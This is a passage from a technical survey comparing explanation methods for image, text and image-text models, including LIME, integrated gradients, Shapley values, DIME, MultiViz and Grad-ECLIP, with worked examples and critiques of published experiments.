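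Garreau and Mardaoui give no bound on the error of this approximation. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves a related bound for a class of attribution methods that includes Shapley values. The difference between any method in the class and the gradient multiplied by x − x′ shrinks with the model's second derivatives. Methods in the class must satisfy completeness, meaning that their scores add up to the change in output. LIME does not generally satisfy this condition, so the evidence for its link to integrated gradients in non-linear models is experimental.

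### Experiments on image classifiers

Garreau and Mardaoui compared the two methods on 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 larger photographs from the ImageNet challenge. They ran LIME with 1,000 masks and integrated gradients with 20 steps, and listed the superpixels with the largest positive scores from each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three superpixels have an index of 3/7, or 0.43. Two lists of five chosen at random from 60 superpixels would have an index of about 0.05.

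| Model | Images | Layers | Overlap, top 5 | Overlap, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
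| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The agreement is far above chance for every model but falls as the networks get deeper. For InceptionV3, the two methods typically share two or three of their top five superpixels. The coefficient values differ more than the lists do, and Garreau and Mardaoui call the values "quite different". They did not report how well two LIME runs agree on the same photographs, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

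Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient computations per image, compared with LIME's 1,000 forward passes. If a forward and backward pass together take three times as long as a forward pass, integrated gradients need about 6% as much computation as LIME, before any savings from batching. The experiment did not test which method was more faithful or include image-text models, although CLIP with a fixed caption is an image model for this purpose.

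### The limit for text

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved the same kind of convergence for text. Unlike LIME's image code, its text code chooses the number of words to remove uniformly at random, and it removes every copy of a chosen word.

They worked out the limit for linear models that receive a text as TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. The code scales these values so that their squares add up to 1. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 × λ × its TF-IDF value, where λ is the model's weight for that word. The gradient multiplied by the input is λ × the TF-IDF value, so both methods rank the words in the same order. The factor is not 1 because deleting some words raises the scaled values of the rest, so a model that is linear in its TF-IDF input is not quite linear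 in LIME's masks.

The kernel width can change the sign of a coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

### A worked example with one region and one word

The following example is the author's own illustration. Suppose a model's output depends on one image region v and one word t, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if hidden:

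f = 0.1v + 0.2t + 0.6vt

The last term is the cross-modal interaction. The four possible outputs are:

| | Word hidden | Word present |
|---|---|---|
| Region hidden | 0 | 0.2 |
| Region present | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Masking only the region lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, so the region's score is 0.7. Masking only the word lowers it to 0.1, so the word's score is 0.8. The scores add up to 1.5, 0.6 more than the original output, because both include the whole interaction. The plain gradient at the original input gives the same scores. Its components are 0.1 + 0.6t and 0.2 + 0.6v, which equal 0.7 and 0.8 when v and t are both 1.

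Now suppose LIME masks both units and gives all four masks equal weight. The average output is 0.5 with the region and 0.1 without it, so the region's coefficient is 0.4. For the word, the averages are 0.55 and 0.05, so its coefficient is 0.5. The two add up to 0.9.

Integrated gradients raise v and t together from (0,0) to (1,1). Along this path, the derivative with respect to v rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and averages 0.4, while the derivative with respect to t averages 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.4 and 0.5, because they average over the two orders in which the region and the word can be added. The region adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, and the word adds 0.2 or 0.8.

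| What changes | Scores from masking | Scores from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, with the other kept | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.7 and 0.8 (plain gradient) |
| Both units | 0.4 and 0.5 (LIME with equal weights, Shapley values) | 0.4 and 0.5 (integrated gradients) |

The difference in this example comes entirely from what stays fixed, not from the choice between masking and gradients. Integrated gradients would also give the region 0.7 if the word stayed present along the whole path.

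*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point in general terms. The attribution from masking one feature is that feature's value times the average derivative as it alone rises from zero. Integrated gradients instead average the derivative as all features rise together. This difference can affect deletion tests. On one handwritten digit, removing pixels in the order set by single-pixel masking changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients did better.

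Random sampling can also estimate a gradient directly. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of hiding units. They proved that, in expectation, its coefficients equal the output of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The two methods therefore estimate the same quantity, though SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples in their experiments.

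### How the kernel changes the result

LIME normally gives more weight to masks that hide fewer units. Garreau and Mardaoui write the weight as exp(−D²/2ν²), where ν is the width. The extra 2, which the original paper's formula lacks, makes the weights fall off more slowly. With only the region and the word as units, and a distance of 1 for the mask that hides both, the coefficients are:

| Kernel width ν | Region | Word | Sum |
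|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide (equal weights) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 1.26 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.50 |

A narrower kernel moves joint LIME towards the scores from masking one modality at a time. At the default width, the mask that hides both units has a weight of only 0.0003, so the surrogate fits the other three masks, which hide one unit or neither, almost exactly.

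This effect largely disappears when there are many units, because hiding one more hardly changes a mask's weight. If the region and the word are two of 60 units and the other 58 have no effect, the default kernel gives about 0.41 and 0.51. The same software with the same settings can therefore count an interaction almost twice in a short input and about once in a long one.

### Interactions among more than two units

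LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients all split an interaction between two units equally, but they differ for larger groups. Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a shape is bright. If the shape spans p superpixels, LIME with a wide kernel gives each of them a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1), even those that contain only a small part of the shape.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) derives the corresponding shares for other methods. Masking one unit at a time gives each unit the whole interaction, while Shapley values give each unit 1/p of it. Integrated gradients also give 1/p if the interaction is a simple product. The shares for text LIME in the table follow from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for a long text and a wide kernel.

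| Units in the interaction | One at a time | Image LIME | Text LIME | Shapley values, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

For example, Deng and colleagues consider a scene classifier whose output is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book. With all three objects present, the output is 5. Masking one object at a time gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, a total of 9. Shapley values add up to 5. Image LIME would give 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, a total of 4.5. LIME therefore credits only part of the interaction when an answer depends on a region and two or more words together.

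### Where the agreement fails

LIME and integrated gradients can disagree completely when a model has sharp non-linearities. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients assign zero to every pixel. LIME still works because it compares outputs on both sides of a jump. The methods disagree in the same way on the shape detector. If the shape lies within one superpixel, LIME gives that superpixel 1 and integrated gradients give it 0.

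A steep but continuous rise causes a related problem. Suppose the output climbs from 0 to 1 within one hundredth of the path. Twenty evenly spaced steps will usually miss the climb and give a total of 0 instead of 1. If one step lands on it, the derivative there is 100, so the average over the 20 steps is 5.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative without assumptions about how simple or robust the model is. Two methods can therefore agree on a prediction and still reveal little about how the model behaves on other inputs. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), LIME and several gradient methods all approximate the model locally but over different neighbourhoods, and no method is best for every neighbourhood.

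Words pose a different problem because they are either present or absent. In the example with one region and one word, replacing 0.6vt with 0.6v²t leaves all four outputs unchanged, so LIME and Shapley values stay the same. Integrated gradients depend on the output at intermediate points, so they change from 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.4, which reverses the ranking.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares LIME with gradients on a text classifier with a single attention layer. The formulas for the two explanations have the same leading term, the word's attention weight multiplied by its contribution to the output. LIME subtracts the corresponding term for the token that replaces the word. When the two terms are similar, LIME's coefficient is near zero, even if the word has a large gradient.

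Fill values can make the two methods disagree even when the model is linear. Suppose a model gives every pixel in a bright superpixel the same positive weight λ. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the superpixel a large score, but LIME with its default mean-colour fill gives it zero. A fair comparison has to use LIME's filled image as the baseline for integrated gradients and, for text, the embedding of LIME's replacement token instead of a vector of zeros.

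## DIME separates unimodal effects from interactions in visual question answering

When LIME masks one modality at a time, each coefficient mixes a unit's own effect with the effect of its interactions with the other modality. In *DIME*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the model's score into an image part, a text part and an interaction part before using LIME to explain them.

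The main example used to illustrate DIME is a photograph of a glass table, a glass bottle and a wine glass. The question is "What is the table made of?", and LXMERT's answer is "glass". Plain LIME highlights the bottle and parts of the table. DIME's explanation of the image part highlights the bottle, the wine glass and the table, since all three raise the score of "glass" regardless of the question. Its explanation of the interaction between image and question highlights only the table.

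### EMAP and the additive decomposition

DIME builds on EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), a method from Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* A model is additive if its score is an image score plus a text score, so that a picture adds the same amount whatever the text. DIME writes the score M of any model, additive or not, as

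M(v, t) = g₁(v) + g₂(t) + g₁₂(v, t)

where v is the image, t is the text and g₁₂ is the interaction. The interaction has to average to zero over all images for any fixed text, and over all texts for any fixed image. Without this condition the split would be arbitrary, because one could move any part of g₁ into g₁₂.

To estimate the first two terms, DIME takes N image-text pairs from the dataset and runs the model on every image with every text, including the mismatched ones. Then

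g₁(v) + g₂(t) ≈ (1/N) Σⱼ M(v, tⱼ) + (1/N) Σᵢ M(vᵢ, t) − (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ M(vᵢ, tⱼ)

and the interaction is M(v, t) minus this sum. (The formulas printed in the paper leave out the divisions by N and N², but its algorithm takes averages.)

The proof substitutes the three-part form of M into the averages. Averaging over texts leaves g₁(v) plus the mean of g₂, because the interaction averages to zero. Averaging over images likewise leaves g₂(t) plus the mean of g₁. The overall average is the sum of the two means, so subtracting it from the sum of these two results leaves g₁(v) + g₂(t).

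Hessel and Lee give a small example with three pairs. The scores of the matching pairs lie on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

For the second pair, the additive part is 1.63 + 1.07 − 0.60 = 2.1. The model's score is 3.0, so the interaction is 0.9. For the first pair, the additive part is −0.8 and the interaction is −0.5. Hessel and Lee proved that no other additive function comes closer to the nine scores in squared error.

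EMAP replaces a model's scores with their additive part and measures how much accuracy the model loses. On samples of 500 VQA questions, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5%, compared with 23.4% for always giving the most common answer. Many of LXMERT's correct answers therefore depend on interactions between the image and the question. Hessel and Lee also tested seven tasks built from social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet with a picture, and on six of them the best model's performance almost didn't change.

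A model's score can contain an interaction even if removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose a score is 1 if a region and a word are both present and 0 otherwise. If the four cases are equally likely, the additive part of the score is 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when only one is, and −0.25 when neither is. Thresholding the additive part at 0.5 still classifies every case correctly.

### Four explanations of one prediction

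DIME uses LIME to show which image regions and words matter, which EMAP does not do. It explains the additive part of a prediction and the interaction separately, masking the image in one run and the text in another, so each prediction gets four explanations. For each masked image, DIME runs the model with all N texts and recomputes the averages.

With fixed masks and weights, LIME's ridge regression is linear in the model's outputs, so explaining an average of outputs gives the average of their explanations. Apart from a correction of size 1/N, DIME's image explanation of the additive part is therefore the average of N plain LIME explanations of the same picture and answer, one for each text. The image explanation of the interaction is the plain LIME explanation minus the explanation of the additive part.

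In the table example, the bottle raises the score of "glass" by about as much for the question about the table as for the average question, so its effect appears in the image part and not in the interaction. The answer depends on the whole score, which the bottle still raises through the image part. The example therefore doesn't justify Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that LXMERT certainly identified the table, and not the bottle, as the reason for its answer. A direct test would be to hide the bottle and check whether "glass" remains the top answer.

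The split also depends on which questions DIME swaps in. In the earlier example with one region and one word, the output was 0.1v + 0.2t + 0.6vt, and masking the region when the word was present lowered it by 0.7. If a share q of the swapped-in questions contains the word, masking the region lowers the output by an average of 0.1 + 0.6q across all the swapped-in questions, and DIME assigns the remaining 0.6(1 − q) to the interaction.

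| Share of questions with the word | Region, additive part | Region, interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.06 |

The model is the same in all three rows, so a unimodal effect in DIME is an average effect over a particular set of questions. If all the swapped-in questions were about what tables are made of, most of the pictured table's effect on "glass" would move from the interaction to the image part.

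The interaction explanations consist of one map of the image and one list of words, so they don't show which word belongs with which region. FIxLIP, a later method for CLIP-like models, estimates this directly.

### The number of model runs

Running LIME directly on the additive part takes S × N² forward passes for S masks, because every mask requires averages over N² pairs. Most of these passes would repeat earlier ones, since masking one image changes only the N scores that involve it. Lyu and colleagues therefore run all N² pairs once and store the scores in a table. For each mask, they replace N entries and recompute the averages. Once the table is complete, explaining one modality takes S × N passes, which can be used to explain both the additive part and the interaction.

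With 800 masks per modality and 100 swapped-in examples, the numbers are:

| Procedure | Passes to explain image and text |
|---|---|
| Plain LIME, one modality at a time | 1,600 |
| DIME, computed directly | 16,000,000 |
| DIME with a stored table | 160,000, plus 10,000 once for the table |

At 1,000 passes per second, this comes to 1.6 seconds for LIME, almost four and a half hours for direct DIME and under three minutes for DIME with a table. These numbers are realistic, since Qin and colleagues counted an average of about 181,000 passes per explanation for CLIP when they reran DIME with 800 masks.

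For a single example, LIME's coefficients don't depend on the table. The table's remaining entries shift the output by the same amount for every mask, which changes only the intercept of LIME's regression. Computing the sizes of the additive part and the interaction for the original prediction still requires the table.

Dual encoders can save more computation. For the image explanations, CLIP has to encode only 800 masked images and 100 texts. Comparing their vectors then gives the 80,000 scores and takes little computation. This requires access to the vectors as well as the final score.

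Adding a third modality, such as sound, requires much more computation. The overall average then covers every combination of N images, N texts and N recordings, which takes N³ passes through the model, or a million for N = 100. The model would also have to run each masked image with 10,000 combinations of text and sound instead of 100 texts. Sampling some of the combinations would reduce the computation but add noise. There would also be four interactions to explain instead of one, with three between pairs of modalities and one among all three.

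### Second derivatives as a cheaper alternative

Because this takes so much computation, *MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to find interactions. If a score is the sum of a text term and an image term, differentiating it with respect to the text and then the image gives zero, so any nonzero result must come from an interaction. The method differentiates the score with respect to one word's embedding, adds up the components of that gradient, and differentiates the sum with respect to every pixel or detected object. In one example, starting from the word "birds" highlighted all the birds in the picture.

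This takes two backward passes per word instead of thousands of runs, and it links a chosen word to particular regions. But it requires access to the model's weights and, like the plain gradient, measures only the effect of tiny changes. For example, the function max(0, v + t − 1) is 1 if a region (v) and a word (t) are both present and 0 otherwise, so its output depends on the combination. Yet its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. DIME would find this interaction because it compares outputs.

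### Tests on synthetic data and with changed questions

To test DIME against known answers, Lyu and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of vectors, d₁ and d₂, each with ten random numbers centred on zero. The label was 1 if the sum of all 20 numbers plus the dot product of the two vectors was positive. A small neural network learned this task with 97.3% accuracy. Because the sum is additive and the dot product is an interaction, the correct explanations for d₁ are d₁ itself for the additive part and the element-by-element product d₁ × d₂ for the interaction. The researchers correlated each explanation with these answers on 1,000 test examples.

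| Correct answer for the first vector | DIME, additive part | DIME, interaction | Plain LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| d₁ × d₂ | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

The results for the second vector are similar. DIME clearly separates the two effects, but LIME's lower correlations do not mean its explanations were wrong. Hiding a number in the first vector removes both its own value and its product with the corresponding number in the second. These two quantities are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so a perfect explanation of their sum would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each, and LIME's correlations were close to that.

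The data also suit DIME because the vectors are centred on zero, so the dot product of one vector with randomly swapped-in partners averages to zero. If the numbers were centred on one, DIME would count some of the product as additive, and its explanation of the interaction would no longer match d₁ × d₂.

For real models, the correct explanations are unknown, so Lyu and colleagues tested whether DIME's explanations changed when they should. They used LXMERT on VQA, and MDETR on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. MDETR is a fusion model with 99.7% accuracy on CLEVR. For 100 examples from each dataset, they replaced the question with another one about the same picture and explained the same answer again. They compared the image explanations before and after the change by cosine distance, which is 0 for explanations that point in the same direction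 and 1 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Additive part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| MDETR on CLEVR | 0.005 | 0.295 |
| LXMERT on VQA | 0.001 | 0.808 |

The distances near zero follow mostly from DIME's construction, because the additive part of the image explanation is an average over N questions and the test changes only one of them. They show that the software works as intended but reveal little about the models. The larger distances show that the interaction explanations respond to the question. Plain LIME's explanations would normally change with the question too, but the researchers give no LIME figure for comparison.

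They also used DIME to measure how much MDETR relies on interactions. Across 100 CLEVR examples, the five largest image weights were on average more than four times as large for the interaction as for the additive part. The gap was smaller for text, where the additive weights were about 60% as large as the interaction weights. A question alone narrows the answer, for instance to a number or to "yes" or "no".

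### Tests with people

Lyu and colleagues asked five people with some background in machine learning to judge LXMERT's predictions on 52 VQA examples. For each one, they decided whether the text alone, the image alone, the interaction, or both kinds of effect dominated the prediction. They answered first with plain LIME explanations, then again with DIME's. Their average confidence rose from 2.23 to 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their agreement rose from 0.18 to 0.57 as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

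This is weaker evidence for DIME than it appears. The annotators always saw LIME first, so they had already studied each example before seeing DIME's explanation. The task also favoured DIME, since it required a split that DIME displays and LIME does not. Finally, confidence and agreement do not establish accuracy, because annotators could all trust the same misleading explanation.

The MultiViz study avoided the first and last of these problems. Liang and colleagues gave different explanations to separate groups of three people and asked them to predict LXMERT's answers to 20 VQA questions. The group that saw explanations of each modality alone was right 55% of the time, and the group that also saw explanations of interactions was right 65%. The higher score supports showing interactions, but with three people per group, the difference could come from who was in each group. The study also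 didn't compare DIME with LIME.

Lyu and colleagues also used DIME to sort 118 VQA examples by whether LXMERT had identified all, some or none of the relevant image regions. The published counts are 69, 35 and 34, which add up to 138, not 118. The extra 20 are all among the questions that LXMERT answered correctly, so readers can't tell from the counts how often the model relied on the right regions.

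Individual examples from this experiment are still useful. For a question about a dog's paws, the interaction explanation highlighted a nearby cat that was also white. The researchers found eight cases in which LXMERT picked out the wrong object, but one that shared the relevant property with the right object. Such answers are correct by coincidence, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

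Highlighting the right region doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Liang and colleagues found that LXMERT was right on only 5.5% of the examples in which the correct or predicted answer involved blue, although it often connected the question to the right part of the picture. They examined features inside the network that were active on wrong answers and traced the problem to a bug in a popular version of the software, which swapped the red and blue colour channels when preparing images.

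### Mismatched pairs

DIME's averages include pairs that would rarely occur in practice, such as a question about a table with a photograph of a beach. Statisticians have criticised a similar procedure, which measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values among examples. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call such methods flawed because they make the model extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) makes the same objection. The problem is greater in DIME because the model also runs on pictures with hidden superpixels paired with unrelated questions.

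As with masking, how much this matters depends on the model's training. CLIP learned by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so mismatched pairs were a normal part of its training. LXMERT was pre-trained partly to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones, but its VQA training used questions written for the photographs, so its answer scores for unrelated questions are less trustworthy. One could swap in only questions that suit the photograph, but this would also change the split between the additive part and the interaction.

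### Continuous scores

DIME needs a continuous score for each answer, so it failed on a neural-symbolic model that translates the question into a small program and outputs only one answer. Lyu and colleagues gave that answer a score of 1 and all others −1. Masking parts of the input didn't change the answer, so the scores stayed constant and LIME had no variation to fit. Plain LIME also fails when no mask changes a discrete answer.

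DIME uses the scores before the softmax, because converting them to probabilities can create interactions. Suppose a region and a word each add 2 to the score of "yes", while the score of "no" stays at 0. The score of "yes" is 0 with neither present, 2 with either one and 4 with both, so the effects are additive. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so adding the first raises the probability by 0.38 and adding the second raises it by only 0.10. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a similar effect in a model that predicts survival from tissue images and gene activity. It measures interactions on the logarithm of the predicted risk, since exponentiating would add interactions that the network had not learned.

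### Models with known shortcuts

In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) tested explanation methods on two MDETR models whose reasoning they controlled through the training data. The pictures are grids of coloured shapes, with questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" The first model's training grids had blue pentagons both left of the red circle and elsewhere, so the model had to learn to use position. In the second model's training grids, every blue pentagon was left of the circle, so the model could count them all. The second model was 100% accurate on grids like its own and 49% accurate on grids like the first model's.

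A good explanation of the first model should highlight the shapes that determine the answer, here the red circle and the blue pentagons to its left. Belsare and colleagues measured the overlap as the area shared by the explanation and the correct shapes, divided by the area covered by either. The table gives the averages for counting questions of this type on sparsely filled grids. MultiSHAP uses Shapley values to score pairs of image patches and words.

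| Method | Model that uses position | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| DIME | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| MultiSHAP | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MultiViz, gradients | 0.05 | 0.07 |

DIME's maps spread over much of the picture. For simpler counting questions that don't mention positions, the share of DIME's weight on the correct shapes rose from 27% on sparse grids to 41% on dense ones, but the overlap stayed almost the same. The share apparently rose because the correct shapes filled more of the picture.

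Belsare and colleagues conclude that DIME can't expose the shortcut because its scores for the two models are similar, but the table alone doesn't prove this. Both models have to find the blue pentagons on the left, so both explanations should highlight them. The explanations should differ on the red circle, which the shortcut model can ignore, and on pentagons in the wrong place, which the shortcut model's own grids do not contain. A single overlap score for all the correct shapes can easily miss this difference.

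The researchers also object to EMAP's results. For the model that uses position, the interaction's share of the prediction fell from 0.82 for questions with one reference shape to 0.67 for questions with three, even though questions with three require more reasoning. For the shortcut model, the share was about 0.6. Both results are consistent with EMAP's definition. Counting all the blue pentagons requires matching words to shapes, which is a cross-modal interaction, and the size of an interaction need not grow with the number of reasoning steps. A large interaction share shows that a model combines the question with the picture, but not whether it combines them correctly.

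## Speed and faithfulness of gradient and masking methods on CLIP

DIME took about 181,000 model runs per explanation when Qin and colleagues applied it to CLIP. Gradient methods can explain a CLIP score with one run and a partial backward pass. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a method and times it against eight others, including the masking method RISE. The paper also compares the methods' faithfulness, but leaves out RISE.

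### How Grad-ECLIP scores image patches

CLIP's Vision Transformer turns each patch of the image into a vector, called a token, and adds a class token to represent the whole image. In every layer, attention adds to the class token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. After the last layer, CLIP drops the patch tokens, projects the class token, and compares the result with the caption's vector to get a score. Within the last layer, a patch can therefore affect the score only through what attention adds to the class token.

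Grad-ECLIP starts from this addition, o. The last layer computes a query q for the class token, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for each patch i. Then

o = Σᵢ softmax(q·kᵢ / √C) × vᵢ

where C is the number of components, or channels, in each vector. The softmax turns the similarities between the query and the keys into weights that sum to 1.

Back-propagation gives the derivative of the matching score S with respect to each channel m of o:

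wₘ = ∂S/∂oₘ

These derivatives define a linear approximation of the score, Σₘ wₘoₘ. Because o is a sum over patches, the approximation splits into one term per patch, and each patch gets the score

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × Σₘ wₘvᵢₘ)

where λᵢ is its attention weight. The method enlarges the grid of patch scores to the size of the image.

Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's softmax weights are extremely sparse, so a map that uses them shows only a few patches. They replaced the softmax with a "loosened" attention map, which rescales the similarities q·kᵢ so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. The following invented numbers show the effect for the caption "a dog is playing with frisbee".

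| Patch | Similarity, q·kᵢ / √C | Softmax weight | Loosened weight | Σₘ wₘvᵢₘ | Score with softmax | Score with loosened weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Frisbee | 6 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 10 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.589 | 0.6 |

The frisbee almost disappears from the map with the softmax, but gets two thirds of the dog's score with the loosened weights. However, CLIP did not use the loosened weights to compute its answer, and the patch scores no longer add up to the linear approximation. The method also runs the attention layer with a single softmax over all channels, whereas CLIP splits the channels into 12 groups, called heads, with a softmax for each. The derivatives therefore come from a slightly altered network, and experiments are needed to check whether the map is still faithful to CLIP.

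### Word scores from the text encoder

CLIP's text encoder is also a Transformer, and its end-of-sentence token serves as the class token. Applying the same formula to this encoder, with the image's vector held fixed, gives a score for each word. Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer for the image, but add up the scores from the last eight layers for the text.

The result is an image map for a given caption and a list of word scores for a given image. As with separate LIME runs, the map and the scores are not on a common scale, and they don't show which word corresponds to which region. Zhao and colleagues leave that link to future work, but FIxLIP estimates it by masking patches and words together.

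Grad-ECLIP also works on CLIP's convolutional versions, which end in an attention layer, and on BLIP, another image-text model. It doesn't directly apply to ALBEF, which mixes image and text in further attention layers after the encoders. RISE and LIME can be applied to all these models because they need only the model's output.

### Seconds per image on one graphics card

Zhao and colleagues timed each method on an RTX 3090 graphics card, from feeding the image and text to CLIP until the map was ready. Besides Grad-CAM and RISE, the comparison included several methods built for Transformers:

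- GAME combines each layer's attention weights with their gradients and carries the result through the network.
- M2IB looks for compressed image and text features that preserve the match, which requires an optimisation for every input.
- MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery compare the features of each patch directly with the caption's vector.
- Raw attention simply displays the last layer's attention weights, whatever the caption.

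| Method | Seconds per image | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0114 | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 |
| Raw attention | 0.0117 | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.0117 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.0165 | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 |
| GAME | 0.0228 | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 |
| M2IB | 0.5781 | 0.363 | 0.335 | −0.028 |
| CLIP Surgery | 2.9423 | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 |
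| RISE | 6.2376 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

RISE took about 547 times as long as Grad-CAM, 378 times as long as Grad-ECLIP, 274 times as long as GAME and 11 times as long as M2IB. Processing 10,000 images would take under three minutes with Grad-ECLIP and more than 17 hours with RISE.

Grad-ECLIP is fast because it needs derivatives only at the attention output of the last of 12 layers, so back-propagation stops before reaching the other 11. A plain gradient must pass through all 12 layers to reach the pixels. Raw attention, which needs no backward pass, was only 0.005 seconds faster than Grad-ECLIP.

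RISE's running time depends on its number of masks, which isn't in the paper's main text. If it was between 4,000 and 8,000, the numbers used in the original RISE experiments, each mask took 0.8 to 1.6 milliseconds, far less than one unbatched run takes. At that rate, 1,000 LIME masks would take 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, plus time for segmentation and regression, so LIME would still be at least 47 times slower than Grad-ECLIP.

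### Faster methods were not consistently less faithful

The last three columns of the table come from deletion and insertion tests on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues made each map with the true class name as the text. They removed or added 0.5% of the pixels at a time, for 100 steps, and recorded how often CLIP's top choice among the 1,000 classes was right. Each score is the average accuracy over the steps. A good map has low deletion accuracy and high insertion accuracy, so a larger difference is better.

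Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP both need one run and a short backward pass, but Grad-CAM scored −0.074 for faithfulness and Grad-ECLIP scored 0.137. M2IB took 35 times as long as Grad-ECLIP and still scored below zero. A method's running time is therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness, at least among these seven methods.

CLIP's design probably explains Grad-CAM's poor result. CLIP drops the last layer's patch tokens, so the score has no gradient with respect to them. Grad-CAM therefore has to use the previous layer, where it highlighted points unrelated to the caption. Grad-ECLIP avoids the problem by differentiating with respect to the class token's attention output, which does affect the score.

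A map can have a negative difference and still be better than chance, because the tests stop when half the pixels have changed. The deletion images always show at least half of the picture and the insertion images at most half, so even a random ranking would normally give higher accuracy in the deletion test, and thus a negative difference. The tables include no random ranking, so it's unclear how far Grad-CAM was above or below chance. Because the tests stop halfway, the scores also can't be compared with those of Petsiuk and colleagues, who followed the model's probability until the whole image had changed.

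Grad-ECLIP's lead comes from the deletion test. On insertion, CLIP Surgery scored 0.383 and Grad-ECLIP 0.384. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the deletion test doesn't remove the most important pixels first. When the text was the predicted class instead of the true one, Grad-ECLIP's difference fell to 0.113 but was still the highest.

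The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for most of these comparisons. The tests pair the two accuracy curves step by step, not image by image. Neighbouring steps differ by 0.5% of the pixels and have almost the same accuracy, so they are far from independent and the p-values overstate the certainty. The size of the gap over 50,000 images is better evidence.

### Captions and single words on MS COCO

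Class names are short, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the image test with full captions from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They measured how often CLIP ranked the right picture first for a caption and the right caption first for a picture. Grad-ECLIP's insertion minus deletion was 0.033 for finding pictures and 0.051 for finding captions. GAME scored −0.017 and 0.012, and Grad-CAM scored −0.069 and −0.101. CLIP Surgery, which came second on ImageNet, scored below GAME here, at −0.037 and −0.061, so the order of the methods depends on the kind of text.

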